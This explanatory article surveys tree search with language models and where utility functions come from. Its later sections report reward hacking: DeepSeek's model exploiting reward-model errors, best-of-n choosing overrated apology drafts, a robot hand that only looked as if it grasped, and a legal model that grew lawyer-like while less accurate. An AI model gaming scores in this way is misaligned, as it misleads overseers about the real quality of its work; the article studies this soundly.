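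The experiment shows that a language model can do all three jobs well enough for MCTS to work much as it does in AlphaZero. But the model learned its chess values from Stockfish, and its Connect Four and Hex values from other specialised programs. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a large supply of games and a reliable program to score them. Most tasks people give language models have no comparable data or scoring program.

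### When a program can score the result

In formal mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is valid. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is one step of a proof. Lean works out exactly what is left after each step and accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid. This gives the search a perfect world model and a perfect test of success, as the rules do in chess. A neural network proposes steps and estimates how promising each state is. AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

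At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The search took up to three days on some problems, while the human contestants had nine hours in all. People also had to translate the problems into Lean first, and a valid proof is useful only if the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which Lean can't check.

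AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that runs any version of it and returns one or more scores. Gemini models suggest changes, the evaluation function scores each new version, and the system keeps promising versions as the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search rather than MCTS, but its score is a fully explicit utility function.

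AlphaEvolve used this method to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In both cases, someone could specify what counted as better before the search began.

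### Searching during training

Developers can also limit tree search to training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had tried MCTS without success while developing its reasoning model R1, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues had some success with a small model in *DeepSearch* (2025). They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through long reinforcement learning on mathematics, and chose problems it rarely solved. For each problem, MCTS built a tree of possible solutions, and a verifier gave +1 to a correct final answer and −1 to a wrong one.

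The program passes these scores back along the path, giving more weight to steps near the answer, so training can reward or penalise individual steps. If every path is wrong, the program uses the one the model was most confident in as an example of what to avoid. The trained model answers without a tree, so this is another case of amortised optimisation.

DeepSearch raised the starting model's average on six mathematics tests from 61.70% to 62.95%, using 330 GPU hours. The longest run of ordinary reinforcement learning from the same model reached 62.02% after 1,883 GPU hours. DeepSearch therefore scored slightly higher with less than a fifth of the GPU time, but the starting model had itself taken 24,000 GPU hours to train.

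The gain also depended on the details of the method. A plain version scored 60.27%, below the starting model. The full version chooses which state to extend next by comparing all the open ends of the tree, whereas the usual UCT method walks down from the root. That change alone added 0.63 points. Wu and colleagues measured each refinement on the same six tests, so part of a difference this small may come from choosing refinements that happened to suit those tests.

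### What a tree costs

Tree of Thoughts cost $0.74 per game in the Game of 24 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, while 100 chains of thought cost $0.47, so one tree cost as much as about 157 chains. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, describe the tree as nearly four times as efficient as separate attempts, but they measure efficiency by the number of states visited. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the search visited about 70 states per game and called the model four times for each, once to propose and three times to rate, so it made about 280 calls. Most of the advantage disappears when efficiency is measured in dollars, though the tree still solved far more games than the 100 chains did.

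LATS generated an average of about 173,000 tokens for each Wikipedia question it answered correctly. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) tries to save tokens by branching only where it seems necessary. One of its tests used just ten Blocksworld puzzles because of the model provider's prices. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) rebuilds Tree of Thoughts in a general system for running and optimising such searches. The system allows the graph of steps to change as the program runs.

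Xiang and colleagues report a much higher figure for MCTS with Gemini 1.5 Pro. One search tree for a single mathematics problem took up to 20 million tokens, about $100, and up to half an hour. Most of this went to estimating the value of partial solutions, which they did by having the model complete each one 128 times and counting how many completions ended in the right answer. If a completion takes 1,000 tokens, scoring one partial solution takes 128,000, so 20 million tokens are enough to score only about 156.

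The search also wasted effort by sometimes turning back from states with a value of 1.0, from which every completion had been correct. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the part of the MCTS formula that favours branches with few trials. They then tried a simpler search that always extends the highest-valued state, and it made fewer such detours.

When Gemini answered this problem directly, 8 of 128 attempts were correct, so anyone able to check the answer could have solved it by sampling for a small fraction of the price of the search. Xiang and colleagues ran the search because they wanted its record as training data. They also note that, in theory, enough separate attempts would find anything that tree search can find. Tree search can find it sooner, because it drops bad beginnings early and reuses good ones.

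### Which tasks gained

Tree search improved most over a single attempt in puzzles, games and short programs. In many of these tasks, an early mistake ruins the attempt, the search can go back and try another branch, and there is some way to tell a promising state from a hopeless one.

Search helped less when the model already got most answers right or when it lacked the facts it needed. Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on 100 school mathematics problems, and from 82% to 83% on 100 questions that depend mainly on general knowledge. RAP used a weaker model and produced a larger gain on school mathematics, from 29.4% with one chain of thought to 51.6%, but a majority vote of ten chains already reached 46.8%.

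The results were also modest on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the system must buy a product that fits a description. LATS met every condition in 38% of 50 purchases, and the best of 30 separate attempts did so in 32%, a difference of three purchases. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

In the most open-ended test, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. With tree search, the model wrote five plans and voted for the best one, then did the same with five full drafts. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, members of the research team preferred the tree-search passage in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 about equal. GPT-4 also scored the passages for coherence, giving an average of 7.56 out of 10 with tree search and 6.93 with chain of thought. But it gave an average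 of 7.67 when the model revised a single draft up to five times without tree search.

A vote between drafts can pick the better of two passages, but it doesn't measure how good an unfinished passage is or predict where it will lead. This is even harder for conversation, and Schultz and colleagues describe how to design good value functions for general conversation as an open question.

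## Why is tree search harder over text than over board positions?

The rules of chess list the legal moves in every position, make it easy to check whether two positions are the same, and determine who has won. Text has no such rules, so a program that searches over it needs another way to determine what counts as a move, which moves to consider, whether two branches express the same idea, and how good an unfinished answer is. Engineers have greatly reduced the effort some of these problems take, but they still have no equivalent of the rules of chess.

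### The number of branches

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 options for the next token. Three tokens, often just two or three words, allow 100,000³ = 10^15 sequences. If each chess position has 35 legal moves, there are 35^10, or about 2.8 × 10^15, possible sequences of ten half-moves (five by each player). So looking three tokens ahead in a text involves about as many sequences as looking ten half-moves ahead in chess, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens.

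The raw count exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of these sequences are nonsense and the model gives them tiny probabilities. The UCT formula makes no use of those probabilities. It tries every action once before returning to any of them, so it would spend 100,000 trials on the first token alone. AlphaZero uses a different rule, called PUCT, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for language models. In state s, the search selects the step a with the highest

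Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability that the model gives to step a, and the other symbols mean the same as in UCT. With C = 1, an untried step with a probability of 10% gets a bonus of 1 after 100 trials, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets the same bonus only after a million. The rule keeps the search away from nonsense, but also from good ideas to which the model gives a low probability, and the search may need those ideas on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

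Most systems also search over whole sentences or lines. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) treats each line as one action. There are far more possible lines than possible tokens, so the program considers only a few lines sampled from the model at each step. If a solution takes ten lines of 20 tokens each, sampling five options for each line gives a tree with 5^10, or about 10 million, complete paths. A tree that branched at every token, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would have 10^1000.

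But the search can't choose a line it hasn't sampled. If the model writes the right next line one time in ten, five samples will miss it 59% of the time. With 24 samples the figure falls to 8%, but then every state in the tree has 24 branches.

### What counts as a step

The rules of chess define a move, but developers searching over text have to choose the size of a step. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* describes the trade-off. Small steps let the search switch to a different continuation at more points, but they increase the branching and the computation required. Large steps keep the tree small, but their scores guide the search less precisely.

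Researchers define a step differently for different tasks. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) used one clause of a database query or one line of Python. In other systems, every node is a complete answer and every branch is a rewrite of it, so the text doesn't have to be divided into steps.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, start new nodes where the model is uncertain how to continue. Their models can use tools, such as a program that runs code. After each tool result, the search program measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives for each of the next 16 tokens. If the average spread is more than twice that of the preceding text, the program starts a new node there.

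Nobody has shown that any one rule for dividing text into steps is right in general. A line break is a natural boundary in a sum worked out line by line, but one point in an argument may take a whole paragraph. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining a small step in general reasoning as one reason for abandoning the scoring of individual steps.

### One idea in many wordings

In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a program can detect this by comparing the boards. But two wordings of the same idea are different strings of tokens, so an ordinary search treats them as separate branches and explores both.

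Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found equivalent steps, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", side by side in their search trees. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then ran best-first search, which always extends the unfinished solution with the highest score from a learned value function. Sampling ten next steps at each state instead of five raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. They report a three- to ninefold increase in tokens, but it is unclear whether the comparison is with the smaller search or with greedy decoding. When they grouped the sampled steps by meaning, the average group grew steadily with the number of samples, so many of the extra samples repeated steps the search already had.

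Zhang and colleagues worked out what such repeats cost in theory. They measured *regret*, the total reward a search loses compared with choosing the best action every time. Suppose each inferior idea c has m_c equivalent wordings and earns on average Δ_c less than the best idea. After a large number of trials T, the regret of a UCT-style rule is approximately

2 ln T × Σ m_c / Δ_c, summed over all inferior ideas c

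If the wordings of an idea share one visit count, each m_c in this formula becomes 1. So if every inferior idea has m wordings, counting them separately multiplies the leading exploration term by m. This is because the search has to try a branch about 2 ln T / Δ² times before its exploration bonus is small enough to ignore, and trying one wording doesn't reduce the bonus of another.

For example, suppose one approach succeeds 20 percentage points less often than the best one. Over 10,000 trials, the formula gives that approach about 460 if it can be worded only one way, and about 2,300, nearly a quarter of the total, if it can be worded five ways.

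Zhang and colleagues proved the same result for a search tree, if the tree is fixed and finite and each path always ends in the same reward. Both theorems describe the long run, but searches with language models are short. Zhang and colleagues limited their tests to 128 rounds. With a gap of 20 points, the formula gives about 240 trials of each inferior wording, more than the whole search allows. The theorems explain why duplicates waste trials, but they don't predict how much a search of this length will lose.

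One remedy is to merge the duplicates. Wang and colleagues turned each unfinished solution into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged those whose embeddings were close. The standard embedding model often overlooked differences between numbers, which matter in arithmetic, so they trained it further. They produced some of the training examples by swapping one unfinished solution for another and labelling the two as equivalent if the language model's probabilities for the following steps hardly changed.

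These are the results on GSM8K:

| Method | Correct | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 65.7% | 80 |
| Best-of-n | 81.9% | 830 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 |
| Best-first search with merging | 83.6% | 880 |
| MCTS | 83.8% | 10,700 |
| MCTS with merging | 84.5% | 3,030 |

Without merging, best-first search used three times as many tokens as best-of-n and was half a percentage point more accurate. With merging, it used about as many tokens as best-of-n and was 1.7 points more accurate, or about 22 more correct answers on the 1,319 problems. Merging therefore saved a lot of computation but improved accuracy only slightly.

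Zhang and colleagues keep the wordings separate and let them share visit counts instead. Whenever the model passes through an internal state, their program draws 20 random numbers, each either +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict them from that state. Since the numbers are random, the best prediction for each is the average of its draws so far. After n visits, the square of this average is about 1/n, so the program can estimate the number of visits from the size of the predictions. Similar internal states get similar predictions, so exploring one wording should also raise the estimated count for another that produces a similar state.

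In one geometry problem, two branches that continued the same algebra had estimated counts of 11.8 and 12.5. A third branch, which used a different theorem, had a count of 8.5 and so received a larger exploration bonus.

On five mathematics contests, using these counts in both training and testing raised average accuracy from 27.8% to 32.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.1% to 66.5% for its Qwen3-4B. In a separate comparison on 60 of the problems, the new search generated 42% fewer tokens with Qwen2.5-7B and 22% fewer with Qwen3-4B, but took about as long as before. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points on questions that the models answered by looking things up in Wikipedia. The search trees for those questions averaged 1.8 distinct branches at the first level, compared with 4.1 in mathematics.

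It is less certain that shared counts explain the gains. Sixteen training updates on one branch raised the estimated count of another branch with the same approach by only 5.5%. Zhang and colleagues also freeze the small network during tests, so a branch's count no longer rises when the search visits it. Changing the counts only in testing still added 3.8 and 2.7 points, which can't come from a more accurate tally of the current search. The improvement more likely comes from the frozen counts steering the search towards approaches that were rare in training.

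### Scores for unfinished reasoning

A common way to score an unfinished solution is to have the model complete it several times and count the right answers. Xiang and colleagues' search needed so much computation because it used this method. If the true chance of a right answer is 50%, an estimate from 8 completions will typically be off by about 18 percentage points, and one from 128 completions by about 4.

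Wang and colleagues trained value functions on estimates like these. The scores often differed greatly between solutions that all reached the right answer, especially on hard problems, so the search kept switching between branches and left promising ones unfinished. Wang and colleagues reduced the noise by training each state's score partly on the scores of later states, and by averaging several value functions. This raised best-first search's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.7%, about twice the gain from merging duplicates. With both noise reduction and merging, the search reached 85.2% and used 870 tokens per problem.

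Chen and colleagues asked in 2024 how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to be worthwhile. They used CodeLlama-13B, a small programming model, to write database queries and short programs to solve mathematics problems. They simulated evaluators of different accuracy by scoring outputs against the right answer and reversing some of the scores at random. They compared tree search with re-ranking (best-of-n with five samples) and with revising the best attempt for up to ten rounds.

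When the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to overtake them. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

Tree search is more sensitive to scoring errors because it uses more scores. If scores are 80% accurate, a search that uses five will have about one wrong score, while a search that uses a hundred will have about 20. In Chen and colleagues' version, each step received the highest score of any completion that started from it, so one incorrect program with a falsely high score could lead the search into a bad branch.

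Few evaluators of the time were good enough. Given a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher in about 76% of cases on both sets of database questions and 94% on the mathematics problems. CodeLlama-13B did so in 49% to 62% of cases. Showing the evaluators the results of running the programs improved accuracy by up to 30 points, but this was still barely enough for tree search to gain much over re-ranking.

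Those models are long out of date, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current evaluators. The 80% and 90% thresholds also came from one small model and one search program, and could differ for another combination. Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search solved 29.3% of the harder database questions, compared with 32.7% for repeated revision, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. In 12 of the 25 questions that revision solved and tree search missed, tree search had to choose between partial queries with equal scores and chose wrongly. Such ties can happen early in a search, when no correct query has turned up yet and every score is zero.

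Zhang and colleagues ran a newer test with an evaluator that needs no answer key. It gives each finished branch +1 if its answer matches the majority answer among the branches finished so far, and −1 if it doesn't. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B gave correct answers 52.0% of the time when sampled directly and 59.7% with standard MCTS. Before reinforcement learning, search lowered its accuracy from 30.5% to 27.4%.

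This pattern would make sense if weaker models' majority answers are wrong more often, but Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit it. Before reinforcement learning, that model was weaker still, yet search raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 12.4%. These figures also compare search only with single samples. To show that the tree itself helps, a search that rewards agreement should beat a majority vote over ordinary samples.

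*When LLM Meets Tree Search* recommends re-ranking or a small majority vote when an evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness, when the problem is easy, or when scoring uses most of the computation. It suggests spending about 20% to 30% of the computation on evaluation. Random scoring errors are less harmful than a score that measures the wrong thing, which will mislead the search in the same direction every time.

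### When more search lowers accuracy

Kocsis and Szepesvári's guarantee for UCT applies only in the long run. Ugadiarov and colleagues tested a search modelled on AlphaZero's, using a learned value function and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the task, and found that it became less accurate with a larger search budget. Their method, ReSCALE, kept the same model and value function but changed how the search chooses between branches.

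| GSM8K, correct answers | 500–2,000 tokens | 6,000–8,000 tokens | 16,000–18,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |

Best-of-32 with the same value function scored 53.4% using about 3,500 tokens. The largest AlphaZero-style search used about five times as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy. Ugadiarov and colleagues inspected its mistakes and found that it had spent most of its trials on a few steps that ranked highly early on. It then favoured the most-visited step, even when one it had rarely tried might have been better.

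ReSCALE uses *sequential halving* at the root. With eight possible steps and 24 trials, it first tries each step once and drops the worse half. It then tries the remaining four twice each, drops two, and tries the last two four times each. Every step is tried at least once before the search concentrates on the best ones, which matters when each trial means generating more text and the budget is small. In a separate test, replacing sequential halving with the usual PUCT rule lowered the score by 4.7 points.

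On the Game of 24, the AlphaZero-style search fell from 84.3% to 82.9% between the medium and large budgets, while ReSCALE rose from 83.4% to 85.3%. Both beat best-of-32, which solved only 54.1%. So at least part of the AlphaZero-style search's decline came from its selection rule, which a developer can replace. The evidence comes from one small model released in 2023, and the main gain at the largest budget was a slight rise in accuracy instead of a fall.

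### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek tried to improve a language model's reasoning the way AlphaZero had improved its play, by training it on the results of its own tree searches. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps and ran MCTS over those steps, guided by a value model they had already trained. They then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

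When DeepSeek tried tree search over text, the search space was far larger than in chess, so it limited how far the search could extend each node. The model then got stuck in *local optima*, solutions better than their close alternatives but not the best available. The value model caused more trouble, because it guided every step of the search and it was hard to train one that could judge small steps. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, kept improving because its value model kept improving, but DeepSeek couldn't reproduce this with text.

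The researchers also tried a *process reward model*, a network that scores each reasoning step instead of the final answer. Steps were hard to define, and the researchers had no good way to label them as right or wrong. Labels from models could be unreliable, and people couldn't label enough steps. The language model also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model took more computation. The researchers found the reward model useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

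The account gives no scores or search budgets for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to DeepSeek's particular settings. DeepSeek says the failure doesn't prove that the methods can't work, and that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists.

Some of the obstacles are permanent features of text. The number of possible continuations is enormous, and no fixed rule marks where one thought ends and the next begins. Others, such as the limit on each node and the rule for choosing branches, are design decisions, and ReSCALE shows that a better decision can turn a loss into a gain. Training a value model falls between the two because its difficulty depends on the domain. AlphaProof has a value model for mathematical proofs, where a computer can check as many attempts as the developers have the computing power to run. Training one is harder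 for general reasoning, where few intermediate steps have a reliable label.

### Training with trees and with separate samples

Zhang and colleagues compared training on tree searches with DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several separate answers to each problem and favours those that score better than the others. They tested the trained models without search, so any difference came from the training. The table shows average accuracy on the five mathematics contests.

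| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DAPO, favouring uncertain tokens | 23.9% | 53.4% |
| DAPO, with a reward for unfamiliar reasoning | 23.5% | 53.8% |
| DAPO, with a different exploration reward (IMAGINE) | 21.8% | 53.1% |
| Standard MCTS | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| MCTS with learned counts | 24.3% | 54.0% |

Standard tree search added 0.7 and 1.3 points to plain DAPO for the two models. Two of the three methods that encourage exploration without a tree added more than that for both models, while the third, IMAGINE, added only 0.2 and 1.1 points. Tree search with learned counts scored highest, but it beat the best method without a tree by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. The contests have about 30 problems each, so these gaps are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

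Other comparisons of tree-based training, including the one for DeepSearch, show small differences. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues in which TreePO, another tree-based method, did about as well as methods that train on separate samples.

Tree search is also hard to run in parallel. A computer can generate a hundred separate answers at the same time, but each round of a tree search depends on the scores from earlier rounds. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* lists this among the reasons training a model on its own searches is slow.

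In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, search helped much more at test time than during training. Adding standard MCTS at test time raised the accuracy of one model trained with plain DAPO from 21.6% to 27.5%, and of the other from 52.0% to 59.7%. Models trained on tree searches reached 27.8% and 62.1% with the same test-time search. A developer could therefore train Qwen2.5-7B on separate samples, as plain DAPO does, and use tree search only on problems that justify the extra computation, losing just 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on those problems.

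## Where would a utility function for open-ended tasks come from?

Tree search worked best where people could define success in advance, such as a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. Most requests have no such definition. Suppose a woman's brother writes to her after three years of silence, asking to borrow $5,000. She can't spare the money, but she doesn't want to lose him again, so she asks a language model to help her reply.

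A utility function for this request could rank texts by whether they are clear, polite and a sensible length. It could also rank effects on the reader, such as whether he understands that the answer is no and whether he feels insulted, or later events, such as whether he and his sister are still speaking in a year. The sister cares most about the later events, but they are the hardest to score because they depend on the brother and much else besides the letter. A developer would also struggle to collect data on how thousands of such letters turned out. In practice, developers score the text and hope that better texts lead to better events, so even a perfectly built score is a proxy for those events.

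### Scores written as code

Shannon wrote his chess formula by hand, and one could try the same here, adding a point for stating the refusal and subtracting one for every 50 words over 300. A program can count the words, but nobody has a formula for scoring tact. Hand-written scores are hard to get right even for simulated robots. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than optimal.

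Eureka uses a language model to write the utility function, which in this case is a reward function for training a simulated robot. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a description of a task, such as turning a cup, and writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a simulated robot on each one and measures the result with a fitness function that comes with the task. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, with statistics on how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each run had five rounds, and the best reward functions from five runs matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 tasks.

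The fitness function often records only success or failure. Success is rare early in training, so a robot learns little from that signal. GPT-4's reward functions give partial credit, which turns a goal that a computer can already check into a score that is easier to learn from. The letter has no simulator or fitness function. Ma and colleagues also tried a version that uses people's written comments, but that version depends on human judgement again.

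Verifiers have a similar limit. For mathematics, code and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward that gives equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. A verifier for the letter could usefully check that the draft mentions $5,000 and not $50,000, but that has little to do with why the letter is difficult.

### Scores learned from comparisons

People can often tell which of two letters is better without being able to say why. Reward models make use of this. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual formula in 1952, and direct preference optimisation relies on it too. If r is an answer's reward and the number β measures how noisy people's choices are, a person chooses A over B with probability

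P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has 1, the person chooses A about 73% of the time when β is 1, and 62% when β is 2.

For each recorded choice, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of this probability, and adjusts the reward model to lower that loss. With β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 2 has no meaning on its own.

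A reward model can score any text, which no verifier can do. But its score for the letter would reflect the choices of people who have never met the brother, and the comparisons it is trained on may not come from people at all. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier language models judge each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

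### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Good features have positive weights and bad ones negative weights, and the score is

R = (weights of good features present + sizes of the weights of bad features absent) / (sizes of all weights)

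A rubric for the letter might give 5 points for refusing clearly, 3 for acknowledging the brother's troubles and −2 for blaming him for the silence. Totals range from −2 to 8, so adding 2 and dividing by 10 gives a score between 0 and 1. A draft that only refuses clearly scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A blank page scores 0.2 because it avoids the penalty for blaming him.

The sister could read this rubric and change it, which she couldn't do with the parameters of a reward model. But training needs rubrics for thousands of prompts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that keeping so many criteria specific and checkable is hard, so some of them end up as generic templates. Somebody also has to choose the weights, and the judge can be wrong about whether a draft meets a criterion.

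### What selection does to errors

All these scores contain errors, and the effect of an error depends on how hard a program optimises the score. Suppose the model writes n equally good drafts, and each draft's score is its true quality, 0, plus a random error from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Best-of-n then picks the draft with the highest error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value.

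Usually some drafts really are better than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for that case. If true quality and error are independent, normal and centred on zero, an answer with score s has an expected true quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, half of the winner's score is real and half is luck.

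| Drafts | Equally good drafts: winner's score | True quality | Quality varies as much as error: winner's score | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If the score measured quality perfectly, the best of 1,000 drafts would have a quality of 3.24 instead of 2.29. Random error of this kind therefore reduces the gain from searching, but searching more never makes the result worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so that error does no harm.

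True quality falls when the errors favour bad answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A numerical example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what a flaw like this could do to the letter:

| Draft | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
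| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind, clear refusal | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague refusal | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Page of apologies | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks sound on ordinary drafts because it ranks the clear refusal above the vague one, and only 2% of drafts are a page of apologies. But a page of apologies scores higher than the other drafts, so it is chosen whenever the sample contains one. With n drafts, the chance of that is 1 − 0.98^n.

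| Drafts sampled | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting among a few drafts helps because it removes vague refusals, but selecting among many turns up the rare draft that the flawed score overrates. Someone who looked only at the score would see steady improvement. A test on a few dozen ordinary drafts could also easily miss the problem, because overrated drafts are so rare.

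### Gao and colleagues' measurements

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in 2022. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, and then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

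For best-of-n, the gold score fitted the curve

R = d × (α − β × d), with d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is not the β of the Bradley-Terry formula). The curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and beyond d = α / β the selected answers are worse than the model's ordinary output. The researchers chose the curve from searches with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with 60,000. That sixtyfold increase only moves d from about 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-n increases optimization pressure slowly. Reinforcement learning can increase d much further.

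Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers that are much too long. They had seen this in other experiments. Collecting new comparisons on the model's current answers and retraining the proxy should help. By their formula for reinforcement learning, the gain from k rounds of this is proportional to ln k, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going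 from one to two.

The gold model is a weak point of the experiment because the experiment treats its scores as correct even where they are flawed. People's choices are also imperfect evidence of what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Does true quality have to fall?

Khalaf and colleagues looked for a general law. They replace each answer's score with its percentile u among all the answers the model might give. The best of n answers then has an expected true quality of

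∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

where q(u) is the true quality of answers at percentile u. The winner of 10 is on average at the 91st percentile, and the winner of 100 at the 99th. A large search therefore depends almost entirely on how good the very highest-scoring answers are, and a developer has seen few of those.

Their abstract calls a rise and then a fall in true quality "inevitable" for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this. But their theorem establishes only that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. That allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline.

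Even this is too strong, because the theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose answers are good (1) between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and bad (0) everywhere else. Expected quality rises from 0.30 for one answer to 0.39 for the best of 2, falls to 0.01 for the best of 20, and rises to 0.63 for the best of 10,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the result holds if q(u) itself changes direction at most once, which is plausible for many scores but would need checking.

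HedgeTune looks for the amount of selection at which true quality stops rising. It can adjust n, the number of answers generated, or it can keep n fixed and choose among the answers with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ gives a cautious choice, and a large one nearly always takes the top answer. HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with both their ordinary scores and their true quality. A developer could get the true quality from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use every time, but HedgeTune won't work if no such judge exists.

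In the first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the score's ranking among the top few per cent. When the reversal affected the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. The second experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning λ kept it at its peak. Some proxies matched the gold model so poorly that the best setting was to ignore the score.

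### Newer models and rubrics

The same thing happened when DeepSeek trained a much larger model with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Balancing the answer lengths did not prevent this. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks and added the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

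*Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a model on 320 legal questions before and after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also came to look more like a lawyer's work, with more citations, more legal jargon and an average of 86 more words.

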